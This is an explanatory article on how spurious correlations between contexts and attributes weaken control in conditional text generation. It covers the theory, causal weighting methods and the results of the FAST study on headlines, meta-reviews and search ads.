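# Spurious correlations in conditional text generation and their effect on quality and control

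## How generated text is controlled and what makes a correlation spurious

Conditional text generation is the automatic writing of one text from another, such as a headline from a news article or an advertisement from a company's web page. Users usually also want to control features of the output like its length or tone. That control can fail when a model has learned from its training examples that certain inputs go with certain kinds of output.

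A news site may need two headlines for every story, a short one for phones and a long one for desktops. An editor gives the model a lengthy technical article and asks for a short headline, but in the training data most articles like this one had long headlines. The model returns a headline that covers the story and reads smoothly but is too long for a phone. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant et al., 2022), a Microsoft study of this problem, set the line between short and long at 55 characters. Asked for a short headline about an earthquake-warning app, a model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which has 62. A single headline can't show the cause, because models overrun for many reasons. To find out when the training data are to blame, researchers need to separate the effect of the article from the effect of the request.

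### Control codes and plain instructions

Each training example has three parts: a context (x), which the output must draw on; an output (y), which somebody wrote for that context; and an attribute (a), a property of the output that a user might later want to set. For headlines, these are the article, the published headline and the label "short" or "long". A simple rule can assign that label by counting characters. For less mechanical attributes, such as the type of appeal an advertisement makes, people label the texts by hand or use a classifier (a second model trained to recognise categories). In each case, the label is added after the text is written, and nobody told the original editor to write a long headline.

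A conditional language model uses these triples to learn the probability of an output given its context and attribute. It predicts the output roughly one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word based on the input and the headline so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word the editor used more probable. To write a new headline, the program repeats this prediction, adding a word each time.

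The attribute is supplied as a control code (c), a label placed before the context. Later work adopted the form of this method used in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The CTRL model, built at Salesforce, had 1.63 billion parameters, and most of its codes named the kind of source a text came from, such as Wikipedia or customer reviews. Given the opening words "A knife", it writes a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and a review of a kitchen tool under the code for reviews. Adding a star rating to the code narrows the review further. CTRL had only the code and those opening words to work from, while Chai and colleagues also gave their model a full context. Their input consists of the word "short" or "long", a paragraph sign, and then the whole article.

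The code is ordinary input to the model. The model's builders intend the code to determine length and the article to determine content, but nothing in the training procedure enforces this division. Training favours whatever makes the next word easier to predict. If technical articles nearly always have long headlines, the article alone predicts most of the length, and the code adds little information.

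Users of today's large language models rarely see a control code. They type an instruction such as "write a headline of under 55 characters" and paste in the article. The instruction plays the same role as the code, and codes are easy to turn into instructions. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used software to identify the attributes of existing sentences, turned each attribute into a phrase such as "Write something with positive sentiment", and trained a model on the sentences with these phrases placed before them. Where a task had a context, they combined it with the attributes in one request, for example to paraphrase a given question using the keyword "distance". *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (2022) specifies the same topics and restrictions as both codes and sentences, and treats the sentences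 as closer to real use.

Unlike a code, a sentence can describe an attribute that no training label covered. But it still appears in the input beside a context that may conflict with it. When developers derive instructions from finished texts, as Zhou and colleagues did, the instructions reproduce any correlation that already existed between the contexts and the attributes.

Developers usually teach a model to follow codes or instructions by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on examples of a particular task. For instance, *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes on instructions that name an attribute, each paired with a text that has it. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the chosen one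 more probable. One method uses a separate reward model to predict those choices, and its scores then guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without an explicit reward model, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes in its survey of control methods.

### Missed attributes and side effects

In the headline example, the output lacks the requested attribute. The editor asked for a short headline, but the model wrote a long one because the article's content was associated with long headlines.

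Control can also go wrong when the generated text has the requested attribute. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) consider a model that writes reviews with a requested sentiment. They constructed training data in which restaurant reviews were mostly positive and reviews of other businesses were mostly negative. A model trained on such data can respond to a request for a positive review by writing about a restaurant, even though the user didn't specify a subject. This is a side effect, a change in an attribute that the user did not ask to change. Hu and Li give a more serious example from earlier research on biographies, in which models tended to write about nurses and yoga teachers when asked for a woman's biography, and about architects and attorneys when asked for a man's.

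A missed attribute comes from a correlation between the context and the attribute, while a side effect comes from a correlation between the requested attribute and something else in the output. Side effects can therefore occur even without a context. In the review example, the type of business is a confounder (z), a factor that influences both the attribute and the rest of the text. The difference between the two failures matters when repairing a system, because a check on the requested attribute catches the overlong headline but misses the unwanted restaurant, and a method that pushes harder for "positive" may bring in more restaurants.

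### Measuring control

To find out whether a model follows the request or the context, researchers need cases where the two conflict. Suppose an editor gave an article a long headline. A request for a long headline on that article is called factual because it matches what the editor did, while a request for a short one is called counterfactual because it doesn't. In a dataset with nine types of advertisement, each ad yields one factual request and eight counterfactual ones.

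Success on factual requests is weak evidence of control, because a model that ignored the code and guessed the length from the article would often get them right. Such guesses usually fail on counterfactual requests, so a drop in success from factual to counterfactual requests suggests that the model relies on the context. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because an individual editor's choice may not follow the general pattern. When an editor has given a short headline to the kind of article that usually gets a long one, the factual request goes against the correlation and the counterfactual request follows it. Some counterfactual requests are also harder for reasons unrelated to any flaw in training.

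In both cases, researchers measure success by control accuracy, the share of outputs that show the requested attribute. A rule can check length, but sentiment and advertising appeal require a classifier or human judges, which makes the accuracy figure less reliable. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, warn that two classifiers can give the same system very different scores and even rank competing systems differently, so they average the scores from three. They also object to the common practice of averaging the two accuracies when a request combines two attributes, such as positive sentiment and a sports topic, because the average overstates the performance of a system that rarely gets both right in the same text.

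A classifier can also share the model's bias. If it learned sentiment from data with many positive restaurant reviews, it may treat the mention of a restaurant as a sign of positive sentiment and label texts as positive when they are not. Hu and Li therefore train their evaluation classifier on a large dataset without this correlation. To measure side effects, they add a second classifier that predicts the unrequested attribute, here whether the review concerns a restaurant, and count how often its prediction matches the requested sentiment. With two equally common options, a match rate of one half means that the two attributes vary independently, while a rate well above half means that the correlation is still present in the output.

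### Measuring quality

If the request is for a short headline, a one-word headline counts as a success under control accuracy. Researchers therefore report control accuracy alongside a measure of quality, but each of the usual quality measures has gaps that matter for the study of spurious correlations.

ROUGE compares the generated text with a reference that a person wrote for the same context. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. ROUGE is inexpensive and easy to repeat. However, *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) points out that it depends on exact word choice, so a good paraphrase scores badly, and that it cannot detect factual errors. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025)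 adds that an answer that reuses most of the reference's phrases can score well even if it gets the central fact wrong.

Scoring a headline by the words it shares with a reference can penalize it for being a different length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. A correct twelve-word reply that names the author and the year shares only one word with that reference. It gets about 0.15 on the usual score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of the reply found in the reference against the share of the reference found in the reply. Similarly, a model that follows a request for a short headline loses points if the only reference is the long headline the newspaper ran. A second reference of the right length would prevent this.

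Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it requires no reference text. A value of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each next word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely candidates. Low perplexity is an unreliable sign of fluency, though researchers use it as one. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, show that short texts tend to get higher values than long ones, that repetition lowers the value, and that punctuation alone can change it considerably. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, raise similar problems and add that fluent prose in a complex style can get a poor value. They argue for scoring control and fluency separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.

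Human ratings come closest to what a reader would think, but they depend on who the raters are and what question they answer. Chai and colleagues used trained professional judges, who marked each advertisement good or bad on four points: its language, whether it sounded human, whether it made false claims, and whether it suited the web page it advertised. A single overall score hides these distinctions. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected ratings of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to texts. They found that overall scores give factual errors little weight, and that raters miss more of those errors when the wording is assertive. These problems matter for training as well as evaluation, because preference training uses the same kind of judgement.

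Careless raters are a more ordinary problem. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid crowd workers to mark errors in short promotional texts about hotels. Only 24% passed the attention checks, even though they were offered a bonus for passing. Experts who reviewed a sample found no real error in just over half of the marked passages.

Companies that publish headlines or ads can also observe what readers do. An A/B test shows different versions of a text to randomly chosen readers and compares the results, usually clicks. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because neither the subject of the story nor the habits of its audience determines who sees which version. In records of past clicks, both can affect who saw what. Even a well-run A/B test measures only what the company chose to count, so a misleading headline can win if it gets more clicks.

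### When a link between context and attribute is legitimate

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that strictly. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it did harm.

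The link between technical articles and long headlines fits none of these well. It will probably hold for next month's articles. Human editors act on it, perhaps because a complicated story takes more words to announce, and it harms nobody. It may also be causal. When the user has no preference about length, a model should follow it. It becomes a problem only when a user asks for a short headline and the model still bases the length on the article. So "spurious" here means a regularity that helps prediction in the training data but should not determine the output when the user asks for something else. This fits Bell and Wang's broader conclusion that the label usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is seldom a property of the data.

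Sometimes, however, the context should override the request. One task in Chai and colleagues' study is to write the next sentence of a meta-review, in which the person handling a paper at a scientific conference weighs up the reviewers' reports. The codes name types of sentence, such as "strength", "weakness" or "rebuttal process", which covers how the paper's authors replied to their critics. In one example the input does not mention a reply, but under the code "rebuttal process" the model wrote that the authors had addressed some of the concerns in the rebuttal. A classifier that checks only the type of sentence would count this invented claim as a success.

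One test in such cases is whether a careful human writer could meet the request from the context without making anything up. A writer can nearly always produce a short headline, so it is reasonable to correct for an article that tends to lead to a long one. A writer can often produce a "weakness" sentence about a well-liked paper, since even friendly reviewers tend to list a few complaints. It is less clear that a writer could produce an advertisement about price for a web page that mentions no prices. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an attribute that suits any context. They designed their advertising categories to meet this assumption, but the meta-review categories came from an existing dataset, and not all of them meet it.

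## Theory: why correlated training examples weaken control

If a correlation is spurious only because a user wants something else, nobody can identify it as spurious from the data alone. Some researchers have looked for definitions that depend less on the user. These definitions and the causal reasoning that goes with them lead to different explanations of why a model does not follow a request.

### Dependence and invariance

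Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest definition in *Competency Problems*, which studies classifiers that label texts, for example as positive or negative. For tasks that require understanding language, they call any single feature of the text spurious if the label depends on it at all. With two labels, each should have a probability of one half whichever word the text contains. The word "amazing" fails this test because most film reviews that use it are positive. Gardner and colleagues argue that a competent reader would not judge a review by that word, since it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences.

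They also show why a larger dataset may not help. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a dataset's builders reject a share r of the negative reviews that contain it. Of the remaining reviews with "amazing", a share of 1/(2 − r) are positive, which is two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way only makes the estimate of this share more precise.

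Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines this definition with an invented grammar that produces short restaurant comments. The grammar can link pizza with praise and sushi with complaints, so that, for example, nine in ten comments about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in a finished comment leaves the sentiment unchanged. Eisenstein describes the label (sentiment) as counterfactually invariant to the feature (the food word).

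A feature can also affect the label without predicting it by itself. In the same grammar, sentiment depends on how "was" or "was not" combines with an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". If half of the positive comments and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that dependence between a feature and the label is a "necessary but insufficient" condition for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. The harmful cases are those where a feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label, and finding them takes knowledge of the subject.

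Headline length seems to be such a case, at least in part, because an article's topic predicts it but does not determine it.

### The backdoor argument

Chai and colleagues also define the problem as dependence, p(a|x) ≠ p(a), which means that the probability of an attribute given the context differs from its overall probability. This happens if, for example, 35% of all headlines are short but only 10% of headlines on technical articles are. They compare this dependence to a violation of "ignorability" and argue that it could open "backdoor paths" that distort what the model learns about the code.

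Ignorability and backdoor path are terms from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) explains ignorability with an online forum whose members can show a male or a female icon beside their posts. The question is whether the female icon reduces the number of likes. Ignorability requires the choice of icon to be statistically independent of the likes each post would get under either icon. Choosing icons by coin flip would guarantee this. If members choose for themselves, experienced members might be more likely to pick the female icon and also write more popular posts. Experience then connects icons with likes by a route other than the icon's own effect, called a backdoor path.

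Comparing posts from equally experienced forum members can close this path. The weaker requirement, which Feder and colleagues call conditional ignorability, is independence only among cases with the same values of the observed confounders.

For headlines, the code corresponds to the icon, the headline corresponds to the likes, and the article is the possible confounder. But the model receives the article as input and learns p(y|x,c), the probability of a headline given both the article and the code. Its estimate of the code's effect is therefore already based on headlines with different codes for similar articles, which closes any backdoor path through the article. The condition p(a|x) ≠ p(a) is compatible with conditional ignorability, so it does not establish confounding.

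The objection is stronger because the codes come from counting characters, so every headline with the code "short" is short, including those on technical articles. Therefore p(a = short | x, c = short) = 1 wherever that code occurs, even if only one technical article in a thousand has it. An ideal model with unlimited data would match these probabilities, and its headlines would always have the length the code specifies.

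This is an analysis of the argument, not a finding from Chai and colleagues' experiments. It is consistent with their models neglecting the code, but it implies that the correlation alone did not cause the neglect. Likely contributing causes are a shortage of rare combinations, errors in the codes, confounders that can't be inferred from the context, and patterns learned in earlier training.

### Too few examples of rare combinations

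The ideal model can learn from any combination, however rare, but a real dataset may contain only a few short headlines on technical articles. Overlap, which Feder and colleagues call positivity, requires every attribute to have a probability strictly between zero and one in every kind of context. It is weak when some of these probabilities are very small.

Weak overlap reduces what a model gains from reading the code. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this gain in *Steerable by Design*. They trained language models with a separate input that lists features of the upcoming text, such as its subject matter. Like a control code, this input comes from the text the model has to predict. The models are trained to minimise a loss, which is large when they give the actual text a low probability. They prove that ignoring the input raises the lowest achievable loss by I(y; c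 | x), in the notation used for control codes. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the code reveals about the output beyond what the context already reveals.

For an exact code, the gain from reading the code equals the uncertainty that remains about it once the article is known. If half of the headlines for a certain kind of article are short, the gain is one bit per headline. If 10% are short, it averages about 0.47 bits, and if 1% are short, about 0.08. These values come from the formula, not from measurements. The gain shrinks as the correlation strengthens, but it stays above zero as long as both lengths occur.

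Castillo and colleagues tried to increase the gain by splicing training documents together so that the preceding text was less predictive of what came next. Splicing increased the effect of the strongest steering by 12.2% in their 400-million-parameter model, but appeared to weaken steering in comparison models without the separate input. This is consistent with the formula, because those models had no separate signal to use when the preceding text became less helpful.

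Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer one explanation for why training would leave a small gain unused. They generated 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the correct label. Another agreed with the label in about 90% of the examples but was ten times as large, and the rest were random noise. They then trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It classified every training example correctly but got fewer than 40% right on new data where the large number usually disagreed with the label.

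The model relied on the large number for most examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues trace this to the standard training procedure, which favours solutions with small weights, since a large number can have a strong effect with a small weight. They prove that the model will rely on the misleading number if that number is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there is enough noise to memorise them.

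A text generator might similarly neglect an exact code. It could follow the article in most cases and memorise the few technical articles that had short headlines. But the proof covers only linear classifiers and requires the misleading cue to be much stronger than the reliable one. A code word at the very start of the input may not be so weak.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for a small neural network. The correct label depends on whether two features differ, much as sentiment depends on the verb and adjective together in Eisenstein's balanced grammar. A third feature usually agrees with the label but does not determine it. The network learns this third feature first, which suppresses its learning of the correct rule. If examples where the third feature disagrees with the label become rare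 enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them falls towards zero. If those examples keep a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule as well.

In that study the misleading cue is simpler than the correct rule. With control codes the correct rule is probably the simpler one, because a single word is easier to recognise than the mixture of topics and phrases that predicts headline length, so the mechanism might favour the code. A long instruction with several conditions is harder to learn, and the model could learn a crude cue in the context instead. Scarcity is thus a plausible cause of weak control, but the proofs concern much simpler systems than text generators.

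### Errors in the codes

More data can provide more examples of rare combinations, but it can't correct a code that is often wrong. Suppose 10% of the headlines for a certain kind of article are short, and a labelling system gets 80% of the codes right regardless of length. Among 1,000 such articles, 100 have short headlines, and 80 of those are coded "short". The other 900 have long headlines, but 180 of them are also coded "short" by mistake. Of the 260 headlines with this code, only 80, or about 31%, are short.

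An ideal model would learn to treat the code as fallible evidence, weigh it against the evidence in the article, and write a long headline for 69% of the requests for a short one. The same codes would work much better on articles whose headlines are equally likely to be short or long, as the calculation shows for several cases.

| Short headlines among such articles | Obedience to "short" if 80% of codes are right | If 95% are right | If all are right |
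|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 68% | 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 100% |

The table assumes that labelling errors are equally likely for short and long headlines and do not depend on the article. Under this assumption, correlation and labelling errors together weaken control far more than either does alone. The correlation does not weaken an ideal model's control if every code is correct. When there is no correlation, the model produces the requested length as often as the training codes are correct.

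Giving the label "short" less weight is appropriate for the training data, where it was a labeller's guess about a finished headline. An editor who types "short" is specifying the length they want, but the model still gives the word less weight.

Research on image generation has found the same effect. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that an ordinary generator learns to follow the noisy labels in its training data instead of the true ones. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) proves a linear relationship between what a model learns from noisy labels and what it would learn from clean ones, and uses it to reduce the number of images that don't match their labels.

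Label noise cannot explain neglect of the length codes in Chai and colleagues' study, because counting characters gives an exact answer. It could contribute in their advertising task, where the classifier that assigned the codes had a macro-F1 of 70%. Macro-F1 averages over the categories and penalises both missed and false detections, so the score is not the percentage of codes that were right and can't be used directly in the calculation, but it does imply a substantial number of errors. People labelled the meta-review sentences, and Chai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels could also be wrong.

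### Confounders and side effects

The backdoor argument works better for a confounder that the model does not receive. Hu and Li express the problem as a difference between observing an attribute and setting it. For a confounder z, such as the type of business in a review, an ordinary model that receives only the attribute learns

p(y|a) = Σ_z p(y|a,z) p(z|a).

The symbol Σ_z means adding up the results for every value of z. The last factor, p(z|a), is the mix of businesses among reviews that have the requested sentiment. Hu and Li propose generating from a different distribution:

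p(y|do(a)) = Σ_z p(y|a,z) p(z).

Here do(a) means an intervention that sets the attribute regardless of the circumstances that usually accompany it. The last factor is now p(z), the distribution of businesses across all reviews. Hu and Li call this calculation a backdoor adjustment.

For example, a dataset might contain 50 restaurant reviews, 90% of them positive, and 50 reviews of other businesses, 90% of them negative. Of the 50 positive reviews, 45 are about restaurants, so under the first formula a request for a positive review yields a restaurant review 90% of the time, and a request for a negative review yields one 10% of the time. Under the second formula, both requests yield a restaurant review 50% of the time, because restaurant reviews make up half of the dataset.

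Control accuracy may be perfect under both formulas. An ordinary model would still have the side effect with unlimited data or exact labels, because the true value of the probability it learns is 90%.

A context can prevent the side effect by determining z. If the user supplies a description of a bookshop, the model has no reason to write about a restaurant, and the two formulas give the same result. Side effects come from whatever the context does not determine. For instance, the text of a news article doesn't show which desk wrote its headline. If one desk writes short, sensational headlines and another writes long, sober ones, a model asked for a short headline may also make it sensational.

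To apply the second formula, researchers need to know z or estimate it, as Hu and Li do from partial labels, and assume that no other confounder remains. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that ignorability is untestable in practice, so researchers can't confirm from a dataset that its builders recorded everything relevant. The 50% is also only the mix in the dataset, and a user who wants a particular kind of business still has to ask for it.

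### Habits from earlier training

A model may also have learned patterns before fine-tuning that conflict with the codes. Unlimited fine-tuning could replace these patterns, but developers fine-tune on limited data and stop early.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured how strongly a familiar task can override an instruction. They told models from the Qwen3.5 family to do something unusual, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or giving double the correct answer to a sum. They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly under normal instructions. On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct option 95.72% of the time when told to pick a wrong one. The largest, with 27 billion, gave the correct option 4.15% of the time. But on one arithmetic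 dataset, the largest model failed more often than the one with 9 billion parameters.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests similar conflicts, including requests for deliberate typing errors and for code without comments. It attributes failures to "cognitive inertia" from standardised training.

Neither set of tests separates pretraining from later instruction tuning, so the habits could come from either. The tests also use instructions that conflict with the usual way of doing a whole task, while a spurious correlation involves particular kinds of context. Still, a habit that only some contexts trigger could produce the same pattern as a spurious correlation. For example, a model that saw many technical articles with long headlines before fine-tuning may lean towards long headlines for such articles even if the fine-tuning data are balanced.

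### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting gives rare combinations of attribute and context more influence in training. It weights each example by 1/p(a|x), where the propensity score p(a|x) is the probability that the example has its attribute given its context. For example, if 80 of 100 technical articles have long headlines and 20 have short ones, each long headline gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each short one gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 100.

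The same calculation balances every other kind of article. If 100 local news stories have 40 long headlines and 60 short ones, the weights are 2.5 for each long headline and about 1.67 for each short one, so each group's weights again total 100. Once long and short headlines have equal totals within each kind of article, the article no longer predicts the headline's length, and p(a|x) equals p(a) in the weighted data.

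Developers can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or draw examples at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. Chai and colleagues chose the second approach. They trained a classifier to estimate the propensity scores from the context because the true scores are unknown. Any errors in its estimates carry over to the weights.

Weighting increases the small reward for reading the code, raising the code's value among the technical articles from about 0.72 bits to a full bit. But it adds no new headlines. The same 20 short ones now count five times each, which may encourage the model to memorise them. With one short headline in a hundred, the weight would be 100, and a single odd example could have a large effect. The same instability affects weighted estimates of how well a text performs. Their variance grows when overlap is weak, as Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues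 (2026) note in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*.

Weighting does not correct errors in the codes. In the noisy example, 260 of 1,000 headlines carry the code "short", but only 80 of those are actually short. Weights based on the article and the recorded code multiply all 260 by the same amount, so the short ones still make up 31%. The 180 mislabelled headlines also gain influence, because each gets a weight of about 3.8, compared with about 1.35 for a headline coded "long". Chai and colleagues mention this risk, noting that examples with wrong labels are likely to have low propensity scores.

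Weighting can remove a side effect if the dataset records the confounder, in which case the score is p(a|z). In the review example, the 45 positive restaurant reviews get a weight of about 1.11 and the 5 positive reviews of other businesses a weight of 10, so each group counts as 50. A model trained on the weighted reviews would write about restaurants for half of the positive requests, as under Hu and Li's second formula. Weights based only on the context would leave a hidden confounder in place.

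### Combinations that never occur

If no technical article in the data has a short headline, weighting cannot help. The propensity score is zero, so the weight would be one divided by zero, and there is no example to apply it to. The argument about the ideal model also fails, because the data do not define p(y|x,c) for a combination they do not contain.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity to separate combinations that cannot occur from those that are missing by chance. A short headline on tax law may be absent because no editor in the sample wrote one, and a larger sample would probably include some. But no amount of data of the same kind would include an honest advertisement about price for a web page without prices.

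Whether a combination is missing also depends on how finely researchers describe the context. Most articles appear only once, with a single headline, so overlap makes sense only for groups of similar articles. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) addresses an extreme version of this problem, which arises when estimating how an attribute of a passage affects a later outcome. Adjusting for the whole passage leaves no overlap, because the passage determines the attribute. The paper proposes adjusting for a reduced description of the text that keeps enough information to account for confounding but discards enough to restore overlap.

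A neural network may handle a missing combination anyway, since it uses the same parameters for every article. If it has learned what "short" means from sports stories, it might write a short headline on tax law without having seen one. The theory does not guarantee this, and a model that has seen only long headlines on tax law could just as well keep writing long ones.

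## Tests on headlines, meta-reviews and search ads

Chai and colleagues tested real data for the problem in two steps. They first checked whether the context alone predicts the attribute, which would confirm that the two are correlated. Then they trained a model on the same data and compared its success on factual and counterfactual requests.

### The three datasets

The headlines came from Microsoft News. For *PENS*, a study of headlines tailored to individual readers, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had collected 113,762 articles from four weeks of the site's logs in June and July 2019. The average article has 549 words and a headline of 10 or 11 words. Chai and colleagues trained on 88,596 of the original headlines, 65% of which counted as long under their 55-character rule.

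PENS also contains headlines by 103 college students, who saw only the body of each article and wrote the headline they would prefer. Professional editors removed headlines with factual errors or an unsuitable length. Chai and colleagues built an extra test set from the rest, with equal numbers of short and long headlines for each article.

For meta-reviews, Chai and colleagues used the dataset from *MReD* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which contains 7,089 meta-reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, dated 2018 to 2021. Annotators sorted all 45,929 sentences into nine types. Two people labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Shen and colleagues wanted users to be able to specify the structure of a whole meta-review, for example a summary followed by a weakness and a decision. Chai and colleagues narrowed the task to writing the next sentence,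 given the preceding sentences, the reviewers' ratings and the reviews themselves.

This dataset is small and uneven. Of the 5,244 training examples, 1,491 are "weakness" sentences and only 24 are "AC disagreement", in which the area chair, who writes the meta-review, disagrees with the reviewers. The 1,503 test examples include close to 200 of most types but 18 of "AC disagreement".

The third dataset has about 6.6 million training ads, each paired with text from the web page it advertises. A classifier sorted them into nine types of appeal, such as price, location, "call to action" and "customer problem". "Product or service" makes up 27% of the training ads and "customer problem" 2%. A search engine benefits from having several types of ad for the same page. "Buy Truck Engines Now" may suit a search for truck engines, but "New & Used Truck Engines" is better for someone looking for a used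 one. *DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system for Microsoft's search engine Bing, with 12 types taken from the instructions that advertisers see when they write ads.

### Predicting the attribute from the context

For the first step, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model well suited to classifying text, to predict the attribute from the context alone. It was right for 73% of the headlines held back from training, while always predicting "long" would have been right for 64%. It correctly predicted the type of 33% of the meta-review sentences and 36% of the ads, compared with 13% and 23% for always predicting the most common type.

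All three datasets contain a correlation between context and attribute, but it is far from complete. Using the article improved predictions of headline length by only nine percentage points over the obvious guess, and the predictor was still wrong about more than a quarter of the headlines. A stronger predictor might find more correlation, but on this evidence most articles leave the length fairly open. This differs from the extreme case in which only one headline in a hundred is short and the code is almost useless to the model in training.

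Accuracy was higher on the training examples, at 80%, 60% and 45%, but the predictor had already seen those answers. A milder version of this problem could affect the held-out ads. Some advertisers have millions of ads made from templates, and Golobokov and colleagues found that a random split into training and test ads worked badly for their system, so they took their test ads from advertisers that were not in the training set. Chai and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. If they didn't, part of the 36% may come from recognising particular advertisers.

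They also looked for what was behind the correlation in headlines. Longer articles were slightly more likely to have long headlines, but the correlation was only 0.1, so article length accounts for about 1% of the variation in headline length.

Chai and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word or phrase in the article a weight for or against a long headline. Among the strongest signs of a long headline were "usa today" and "cbsnewyork", both names of news outlets. "Petfinder", "cartoonist's homepage" and "saildrone", which they describe as a weather service, were associated with short ones. The outlet names suggest that house style matters, so the correlation may have as much to do with who published a story as with its subject. In their introduction, Chai and colleagues suggest that technical articles may have longer headlines, but these examples don't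 support that, because the most technical of them, "saildrone", is associated with short headlines.

In meta-reviews, sentence order is an obvious clue to content. Shen and colleagues found that meta-reviews usually open with a summary and end with a suggestion or the decision, and that a common sequence is summary, strength, weakness. Reviewers' ratings are also a clue. Among accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.5, 70% of the meta-reviews mention a strength and 32% a weakness. For rejected papers with an average of 5.5 or less, the figures are 26% and 79%.

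Some of this correlation comes from the labelling rules. When a sentence gave equal emphasis to a strength and a weakness, the annotators labelled it "strength" if the conference accepted the paper and "weakness" if not. Such sentences were rare, but two with identical wording could get different labels, and the reviewers' ratings would help predict which. The annotators also labelled background remarks to match the discussion around them, so a remark in a list of complaints was labelled "weakness" even if it contained no complaint.

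In advertising, the industry helps predict which appeal an ad uses. Although "product or service" is the most common appeal overall, location is the most common in travel and tourism, "call to action" in the vehicle industry, and "highlight" in retail, where it covers details such as promotions and shipping. Chai and colleagues find this unsurprising because advertisers write what works on average for their pages.

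### Factual and counterfactual requests

For the second step, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, a small model that turns one text into another, with the control code placed before the context. They chose a small model because companies often prefer cheap, fast ones for this kind of work. For every test context, the model wrote one output under each code, producing two headlines per article and nine sentences or ads per context in the other tasks. The team checked headline length by counting characters. For meta-reviews and ads, they used a classifier to identify each output's type and compared that type with the code.

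| Task | Factual requests | Counterfactual requests | Factual, if the model ignored the code | Counterfactual, if it ignored the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 89.6% | 64.1% | 73% | 27% |
| Meta-reviews | 90% | 75% | 33% | 8% |
| Search ads | 76% | 65% | 36% | 8% |

The first two columns of percentages are Chai and colleagues' results. The last two, calculated for comparison, are the scores of a hypothetical model that ignores the code and always writes the type that the predictor guessed from the context.

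The real model did much better than the imaginary one on counterfactual requests, so the codes had a strong effect in all three tasks. But the real model failed more often when the request differed from the original. For headlines, its failure rate rose from about one in ten to more than one in three. Both rates have a margin of ±0.6 percentage points, based on five training runs. Chai and colleagues give no margins for the other two tasks.

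### Two failures in detail

The overlong headline about the earthquake-warning app came from this model. With the code set to "long", the model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA smartphone app fail to provide earthquake early warning?", which has 86 characters. With the code set to "short", it wrote the 62-character version. That version was 24 characters shorter but still seven over the 55-character limit, so it counted as a failure despite the reduction.

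Both headlines closely follow the article's first sentence, which asks almost the same question. The model may have exceeded the limit because it stayed too close to that sentence, regardless of what it had learned about the usual length for such stories. A short headline was possible, since one student wrote "ShakeAlertLA Did Not Fail Its Duty", which has 34 characters and also answers the question. Chai and colleagues print the students' headlines but not the one Microsoft News used, so it's unclear whether "short" was a counterfactual request for this article.

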